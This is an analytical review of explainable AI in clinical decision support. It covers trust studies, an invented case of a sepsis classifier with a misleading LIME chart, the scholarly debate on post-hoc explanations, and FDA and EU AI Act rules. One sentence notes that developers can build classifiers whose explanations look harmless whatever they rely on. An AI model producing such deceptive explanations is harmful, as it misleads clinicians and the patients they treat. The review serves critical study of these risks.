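The Spanish result is worrying if it holds in practice, because the mere presence of an explanation, unlike a system's accuracy, is no reason to follow its advice. Suppose a clinician follows 70% of a model's right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. If an explanation raises these figures to 85% and 55%, the clinician trusts the model more but is no better at telling good advice from bad, because the gap is still 30 points. Higher trust is a benefit in itself only when it rises more for right advice than for wrong.

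Few of the measurements described here show such a pattern. Clinicians in the antidepressant study rated advice with a feature list 3.54 out of 5 for usefulness when the advice was right and 3.48 when it was wrong. Among the medical students, reasons increased the change in beliefs by 0.084 for wrong advice but only 0.030 for right advice, which made the students worse at telling right advice from wrong. More encouragingly, the primary care doctors' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy without AI (a correlation of 0.08), but the correlation rose to 0.49 with written reasons. Written reasons may therefore have helped these doctors judge their own diagnoses, though the diagnoses were no more accurate than with plain predictions.

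In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics became significantly more confident with the AI copilot (p = 0.018), but their diagnostic accuracy did not increase significantly. The paper presents this as a strength because clinicians built their trust by checking the system's reasoning. But clinicians who also become more confident in their mistakes may be slower to order another test or ask a colleague.

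Questionnaires are a weak way to measure how explanations affect clinicians' decisions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists how studies have measured trust, and many asked a direct question such as "Do you trust the AI assistance?" In the sepsis dosing study, however, doctors' ratings of the explanations did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. A doctor may call an explanation useless and still be swayed by the recommendation. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, instead measured how appropriately clinicians relied on a model that estimates the age of a fetus from images. They found that clinicians varied in their trust, reliance and performance, so an average can hide some who did worse because of the explanations.

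### Reviews and the limits of vignettes

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier research that almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but has not necessarily helped them tell correct advice from incorrect. In the sepsis dosing study, however, the feature display did not change how much weight clinicians gave the advice. The 2026 imaging review rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was the LIME comparison with non-experts, and another was a survey of 97 clinicians' opinions of Grad-CAM.

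Most of these experiments used written cases or stored images, which let researchers control exactly when the advice was wrong. Such experiments are well suited to comparing formats but are a much less reliable guide to how large an effect would be on a ward. The doctors who diagnosed skin conditions from a photograph could not examine the patient or ask about symptoms. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography experiment, attributes low accuracy partly to participants viewing the images on personal devices and one at a time, whereas radiographers at work would look at all the images together.

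A vignette study also ends before clinicians can get used to a system. Over several months, a radiologist might learn which scans a model tends to get wrong, or might stop looking at its explanations. The antidepressant study deliberately prevented such learning by naming a new model each time.

The mix of patients matters too, as it did in the British pilot. Suppose a model detects 90% of haemorrhages and wrongly flags 10% of healthy scans. If half the patients in an experiment have a haemorrhage, 90% of the model's alarms are correct, but only 32% are correct in a clinic where 5% of patients have one. An explanation that persuades clinicians to accept alarms could therefore improve their accuracy in the experiment and lower it in the clinic.

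EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* describes a study of AI assistance in live care, covering 9,954 head CT scans at one medical centre in 2021. The assistance did not significantly improve radiologists' accuracy or reporting time. The study tested the assistance as a whole. To isolate the effect of explanations, a hospital would have to give all its radiologists the same predictions, randomly switch the explanations on or off, and follow the patients long enough to learn which predictions had been wrong.

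## What are the risks when clinicians cannot check an explanation?

A clinician can check whether the findings on a LIME chart are true of the patient and make medical sense, but can't see whether the classifier used them. A chart that looks right can therefore lead a clinician to drop a justified doubt about a prediction. Researchers disagree about whether to address this risk with better explanations, simpler models or stricter testing, and US and EU rules are also relevant.

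### What can a clinician check at the bedside?

Suppose a LIME chart lists a lactate of 2.4 mmol/L, a heart rate of 112 and an age of 78 as the main reasons for a sepsis alarm. The doctor can look up the lactate result, take the patient's pulse and judge whether these findings fit sepsis. These checks catch some errors, such as a blood result filed under the wrong name.

To find out whether the classifier used the lactate value, someone would have to change that value, run the classifier again and compare the outputs. A developer can do this in minutes, but a doctor on a ward usually can't, because the software shows only the output for the record as it stands, and nobody should alter a laboratory result in a live record as an experiment.

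*Prescribing a dose of transparency* argues that health professionals must be able to verify the logic behind a model's predictions. The 2026 review *Explainable AI in healthcare* accepts that explanations may be unstable or misleading and relies on clinicians to limit the harm. But clinicians at the bedside are poorly placed to do this because, although they can overrule a prediction that looks wrong, they cannot tell when a plausible explanation is false.

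### A shortcut behind a respectable finding

In this invented case, doctors at a hospital order a lactate test mainly when they suspect sepsis. A classifier trained on the hospital's records predicts sepsis from the presence of a lactate result and ignores the value. Its output starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.50 for any lactate result, 0.06 for a heart rate above 100 and 0.04 for an age above 75. An output of 0.60 or more sets off an alarm.

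The shortcut works while testing habits stay the same. Then the hospital starts testing everyone who arrives with abdominal pain. The table shows the alarms for 1,000 patients after the change.

| Reason for the lactate test | Alarms | Patients with sepsis | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor suspected sepsis | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| New routine for abdominal pain | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| All | 300 | 64 | 21% |

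One of the 200 is a 78-year-old woman with sudden, severe abdominal pain, a heart rate of 112 and a lactate of 2.4, slightly above normal. The classifier's output is 0.70. Her doctor doubts that she has sepsis and suspects a blocked artery to the bowel, which can also raise lactate. The LIME chart lists "lactate 2.4, +0.50", "heart rate 112, +0.06" and "age 78, +0.04". Every item is true, and textbooks link high lactate with sepsis. The doctor stops doubting the alarm, starts treatment for sepsis and postpones the scan that would have shown the blockage.

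The alarm was almost worthless for this patient because the doctor already knew her lactate value, and the classifier added only the fact that someone had ordered the test. But the chart made the alarm look like a second opinion based on her blood results.

This explanation would pass most of the usual tests. The classifier adds up its terms, so a linear surrogate fits it almost perfectly and repeated runs give consistent results. Deleting the lactate result lowers the output from 0.70 to 0.20, so a removal test would confirm that lactate matters. The output would have been the same with a lactate of 0.9, but the doctor has no way of knowing that.

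The chart depends on how LIME altered the record. Here, LIME deleted the lactate result from some copies of the record. If it had replaced the result with other lactate values, as the default software does, the coefficient for lactate would have been close to zero. A doctor can't tell from the chart which method LIME used.

Other patients' charts could reveal the flaw. Many of the 200 have normal lactate, and their charts would absurdly show "lactate 0.9" as strong evidence for sepsis. Someone who looks through twenty charts would probably notice this, but a doctor who looks at only one may not. A developer can also create such a mismatch deliberately, by building a classifier whose explanations look harmless whatever it relies on.

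### False reassurance about single patients

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that current explanation methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or protection against bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommended validating each model rigorously inside and outside the hospital where it was developed, and warned against requiring explainability for clinical use.

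Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) responded to this and six other criticisms in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*. They say Ghassemi's group accepts that explanations can help people understand a model in general, but objects to explanations of single cases because users often can't tell whether the explanation is sensible and fall back on intuition.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) gave a similar warning in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They distinguished interpretable models, whose workings people can follow, from black boxes with a post-hoc explanation attached. They called what the second kind offers "ersatz understanding" (quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*), because people falsely believe they understand the black box better. In the sepsis case, the doctor would probably have said that the chart made the alarm easier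 to understand.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images. If a method highlights a kidney on a scan, nobody knows whether the network recognised a kidney there or something else in the same pixels. But in a patient record, each feature has a clear meaning. They argue that an explanation that lists body mass index and glucose may be enough for a clinician to consider whether the prediction is sensible.

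The lactate case weakens this reply, because "lactate" has a clear meaning to the doctor but the classifier used a different property of the same entry in the record. The reply is stronger when a chart looks wrong. A clinician who sees "lactate 0.9" listed as evidence for sepsis has good reason to distrust the alarm. Checking a chart against medical knowledge can therefore justify doubt much more easily than trust.

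Suppose that 50 of the 200 patients with abdominal pain have raised lactate, including all four with sepsis. A doctor who rejects every absurd chart would dismiss 150 false alarms, raising the share of alarms that are correct from 2% to 8%. The doctor could have achieved the same improvement by looking at the lactate values and ignoring the classifier.

Cinà and colleagues also accept that people prefer explanations that confirm what they already believe. They compare this to the misuse of p-values, which researchers address with better training rather than by abandoning statistics. Training could teach clinicians what a LIME coefficient means, but it could not show the doctor in the sepsis case what the classifier had done with the lactate result. The experimental evidence favours Ghassemi and colleagues here, since explanations did not protect hospital clinicians from deliberately biased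 models.

Individual users can also help find general faults. If a clinician reports an odd explanation, the hospital can investigate whether the classifier makes the same mistake elsewhere. Such reports are worth collecting, but they can reveal only faults that produce odd-looking explanations.

### Models that people can read from the start

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) rejects post-hoc explanations for such decisions. It argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, making the model unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If the explanation is wrong in one case in ten, the user can't tell which cases those are, and so can't fully trust either the explanation or the model.

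Rudin adds that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions using entirely different features. One example involves COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in that model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That term would suit the lactate chart, because it doesn't imply that the chart shows how the classifier arrived at its output.

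A readable version of the sepsis classifier would have to show its rule as "any lactate result: +0.50". The doctor would see immediately that the lactate level played no part and that the rule left out abdominal pain, and could allow for that omission. Rudin makes the same point about COMPAS. Many judges may not know that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime.

Short models also leave less room for data entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If people enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With five inputs, about 5% would.

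Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models are less accurate when the data is structured and has meaningful features. For example, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on data about electrical failures in New York, and a model with three rules predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

Medical studies differ on whether readable models predict as well as complex ones. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) cites several in which a form of logistic regression matched complex models or came close, but it also warns that readable models may be 5–10% worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients. A hospital can't tell from general principles whether a readable model will do as well, so it should ask developers to build both kinds and compare them on its own patients.

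A small loss of accuracy might be worth accepting if it made errors easier to catch. Suppose a black box makes 10 errors per 100 patients and doctors catch two, leaving eight. A readable model makes 13 errors, but doctors catch six, leaving seven. The argument depends on doctors catching more errors with the readable model, which a hospital would have to measure.

For images and ECGs, a readable model is much harder to define. Rudin argues that developers can build some interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy, and suggests models that reason from similar cases. Rudin also criticizes heat maps. In one example, the map of the evidence that a picture showed a Siberian husky looked almost the same as the map for a transverse flute.

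Wang and colleagues describe a compromise they call pragmatic, in which a complex model makes the prediction and the clinician sees a simplified logistic regression. But the regression is another surrogate, so the clinician is still reading a model that did not make the prediction.

### Is proven accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that proven accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors already use treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, so on this view they can also use an opaque classifier that has performed well in proper tests. Wang and colleagues note that doctors adopted general anaesthetics with little understanding of how they worked, and that clinicians act on readings from pulse oximeters and monitors of anaesthetic depth without seeing how the devices calculate them.

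Cinà and colleagues think drugs are a poor comparison. Hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways that the operator needs to control. They also reject the choice between testing and explaining, since a hospital can do both. They argue that trials have weaknesses too, such as unrepresentative patients, high costs and results that soon go out of date.

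The better argument from Cinà and colleagues is that a classifier may become unreliable when its input data change. In the sepsis case, a careful study before the new testing routine would have found that 60% of alarms were correct. The figure then fell to 21%, although the software had not changed. An accuracy-first policy therefore needs continued monitoring, because one successful test can't cover later changes in how a hospital works. The weaknesses described above don't make an explanation a substitute for a trial, and Cinà and colleagues don't claim that they do.

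Explanations themselves do poorly by London's standard. Wang and colleagues found no prospective trial showing that recommendations with explanations improved patients' outcomes. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) reports that none of the kidney disease studies that used LIME, SHAP or related methods had fully validated the explanations with clinicians. A hospital that trusts a classifier because of its explanations is relying on a benefit that researchers have not yet demonstrated.

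### Finding faults during development

Explanations are easier to justify before a model is used on patients. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* gives an example from brain imaging, using an explanation method called ReX. The model gave correct answers for two scans. ReX marked the tumour in one, but in the other it showed that the model had used the patient's eyeball. Developers have responded to this common flaw by digitally removing eyes and skulls from scans before training.

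Cinà and colleagues claim that developers discard the vast majority of models before the test phase because explanations show that they are clinically implausible. They give no count, so the size of this benefit is uncertain. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that some clinical practices also use heat maps for quality control when AI reads chest X-rays, although the maps were worse than radiologists at locating disease.

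Unlike a doctor at the bedside, developers can compare hundreds of charts, change the inputs and retrain the model. In the sepsis case, a developer who noticed "lactate 0.9, +0.50" could change the value to 5.0 and find that the output stayed the same, then delete the result and find that the output fell by 0.50. The developer could conclude that the classifier was responding to the presence of a lactate test, whatever its value, and retrain it to remove that shortcut.

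Even a developer might miss the shortcut by looking only for strange charts. Before the new routine, doctors mostly tested patients they suspected of having sepsis, many of whom had high lactate, so absurd charts would have been uncommon in the training data. A shortcut inside a plausible finding is harder to notice than an eyeball, and detecting it may require deliberate tests of every important input.

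The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Ghassemi's group objects to relying on explanations for individual patients, which isn't necessary when explaining a model to its developers. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to show the chart to the doctor as well.

### Uncertainty, other hospitals and similar past cases

One remedy is to show how much an explanation varies across repeated runs. A chart could give lactate a range, such as "+0.30 to +0.70", instead of a single coefficient. This would warn a doctor when two kidney markers keep swapping places or a coefficient changes sign. But LIME produces the same misleading chart for the lactate shortcut every time, so the range would be very narrow, around +0.50, and could even increase the doctor's confidence.

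The uncertainty of the explanation also differs from the uncertainty of the prediction. LIME can identify the reasons for an uncertain prediction consistently and fail to do so for a confident one. Some developers show a confidence score for the prediction. A score of 90% is well calibrated if about nine in ten such predictions are correct. But Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues point out in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that little research has compared well-calibrated scores with badly calibrated ones.

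External validation would work better against the lactate shortcut. At a hospital that tested everyone with abdominal pain, 21% of alarms would be correct instead of 60%, so the buyer would know something was wrong without an explanation. However, a hospital with the same testing habits as the first would reproduce the 60% figure. A doctor also couldn't tell from the overall figure whether to believe the alarm for the woman with abdominal pain.

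A doctor could instead see how often the classifier was right about similar past patients. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of presenting an AI's performance. Showing participants how the AI had performed on past cases similar to the current one improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, although they did not report understanding the system better. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions.

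The article is about physicians' use of AI, but its abstract identifies the 272 people only as participants, so the result is not evidence about clinicians. A trial with doctors could turn out differently. The result is still promising because this remedy addresses the doctor's need to know whether to rely on the alarm for this patient.

In the sepsis example, the doctor would see "2% correct in patients tested for abdominal pain" instead of "21% correct overall", and would doubt the alarm again even without knowing about the shortcut. A few cases would be enough to show the problem, because an alarm that was really correct 60% of the time would have only a 0.2% chance of being correct at most once in ten cases.

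Deciding which patients count as similar is the difficult part. If the software matches patients only on lactate, heart rate and age, it will mix the two groups from the table and hide the difference between them. If it matches on too many features, it may find too few patients for the percentage to mean much. LIME has a related problem when it chooses a neighbourhood, but past patients, unlike LIME's generated samples, are real people whose diagnoses doctors eventually learned.

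The displayed figure also lags behind changes in practice. On the first day of the new routine, it would still be 60%, because all the past alarms come from patients whom doctors suspected of having sepsis. Hospitals need to record final diagnoses promptly to keep the figure current, and they can't record a correct answer for treatment decisions when the best choice remains unknown. For rare diseases, the software would have few past cases to use.

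Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, also looked for something doctors can verify. They object that saliency maps and Shapley values don't allow this, and tested an alternative that retrieves other cases. A radiologist can compare two X-rays by eye but can't inspect a coefficient that way.

Mingels and Penders found that clinicians already experiment informally with AI systems in practice and develop a sense of how the systems behave. A record of past performance would make that sense more reliable, since people remember striking errors better than routine successes.

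### Do written reasons from language models raise the same problem?

A language model could fluently explain the sepsis alarm by stating that the raised lactate suggests tissues are short of oxygen, that the heart is beating fast, and that older patients are at greater risk. The doctor could check each statement and find it true but, as with the LIME chart, still not know what had produced the alarm.

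A language model's written reasons are less closely connected to the prediction than LIME's coefficients are. LIME runs the classifier on altered records and measures how the output changes, while a language model can write a convincing reason without any such test. If a developer uses a language model to turn a LIME chart into prose, the result reads more smoothly but adds no new evidence about the classifier.

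On the other hand, prose can give a clinician more to check. If the text cites a guideline, the doctor can look it up. If it describes an irregular border on a mole, the doctor can look for one in the photograph. The argument may then justify the diagnosis even if the model reached it some other way. But it can do so only if the text includes the important evidence against the diagnosis, such as the sudden onset of the woman's pain, and the doctor may not notice when such evidence is missing.

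An experiment by Xu and colleagues with primary care doctors suggests that the risk is real. Seeing the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis made doctors defer to it more, and this effect was largest when the answer came with written reasons. Xu and colleagues recommend letting doctors commit to a diagnosis first. Software could also present written reasons as an argument to check instead of an account of how the model works.

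### The US test of independent review

Whether software counts as a medical device under US law depends partly on whether clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as test results or guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

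The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it revised on 29 January 2026. The guidance is not binding, but the criteria are law. Software that fails them is still allowed on the market, subject to the FDA's rules for devices.

The FDA regulates many uses of LIME as devices, however good the explanations are. These include software that analyses X-rays, tissue slides or ECG waveforms. A sepsis alarm is also a device, because it supports an urgent decision. The FDA reasons that a professional with little time is unlikely to review the basis of a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias, its term for relying too much on an automated suggestion.

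For software that uses patient records to support non-urgent decisions, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The description should include the results of clinical validation and enough detail about the data for professionals to judge whether the data represent their own patients. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data.

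One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It fails the review criterion for three reasons: it does not adequately disclose its inputs, it lacks details about the development and validation data, and it does not identify the key variables behind each recommendation. LIME could offer something close to the missing information about key variables.

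A LIME chart could help with the last of these because it lists variables that affected the output, but it could not supply the details about the data or the validation results. A list of variables also does not guarantee that a professional can review the real basis of the recommendation. The lactate chart showed a key variable but still misled the doctor about how the classifier used it.

By contrast, one of the FDA's examples of software that passes is a program that suggests treatments for kidney failure from practice guidelines. A doctor can read the guideline and see how the patient meets its criteria. The guidance allows machine learning methods, so a black box is not automatically excluded. It also says developers may need usability tests, which can show whether doctors understand a chart. Checking that the chart matches the model's behavior would take a separate fidelity test.

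Developers have found this criterion hard to apply. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) called the disclosures in the 2022 version of the guidance "virtually impossible to meet". It was also unclear how developers could explain enough without revealing trade secrets.

### The EU AI Act

The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk AI. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the deadline for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act to 2 December 2027. These include systems for sorting emergency patients by urgency. The deadline for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as many medical devices, is August 2028. A separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026.

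The content of the high-risk duties has changed little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment for delaying the duties without fixing demands she considers excessive. As of December 2026, hospitals and developers know broadly what they will have to do, but most of the duties do not yet apply.

Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover matters such as accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and decide not to follow it.

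Neither article prescribes LIME or any other method, so Wang and colleagues' description of the Act as mandating explainability is too strong if it means a chart for every prediction. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as one possible aid. A LIME chart could be such a tool if the developer had tested its fidelity and explained its limits, but a chart alone could not meet either duty. A chart that makes doctors more willing to follow wrong advice would work against the purpose of human oversight.

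Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The explanation must describe the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, but not medical AI that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a regulated device.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients, and a patient asks why she had to wait. A LIME chart might show which entries in her record lowered her priority score. The hospital would still have to explain what the chart would not show: whether a nurse had reviewed the score, what else the nurse had considered and how much the score had affected the decision. If a second run of LIME highlighted different entries, the hospital would also have to explain why the reasons had changed for the same decision.
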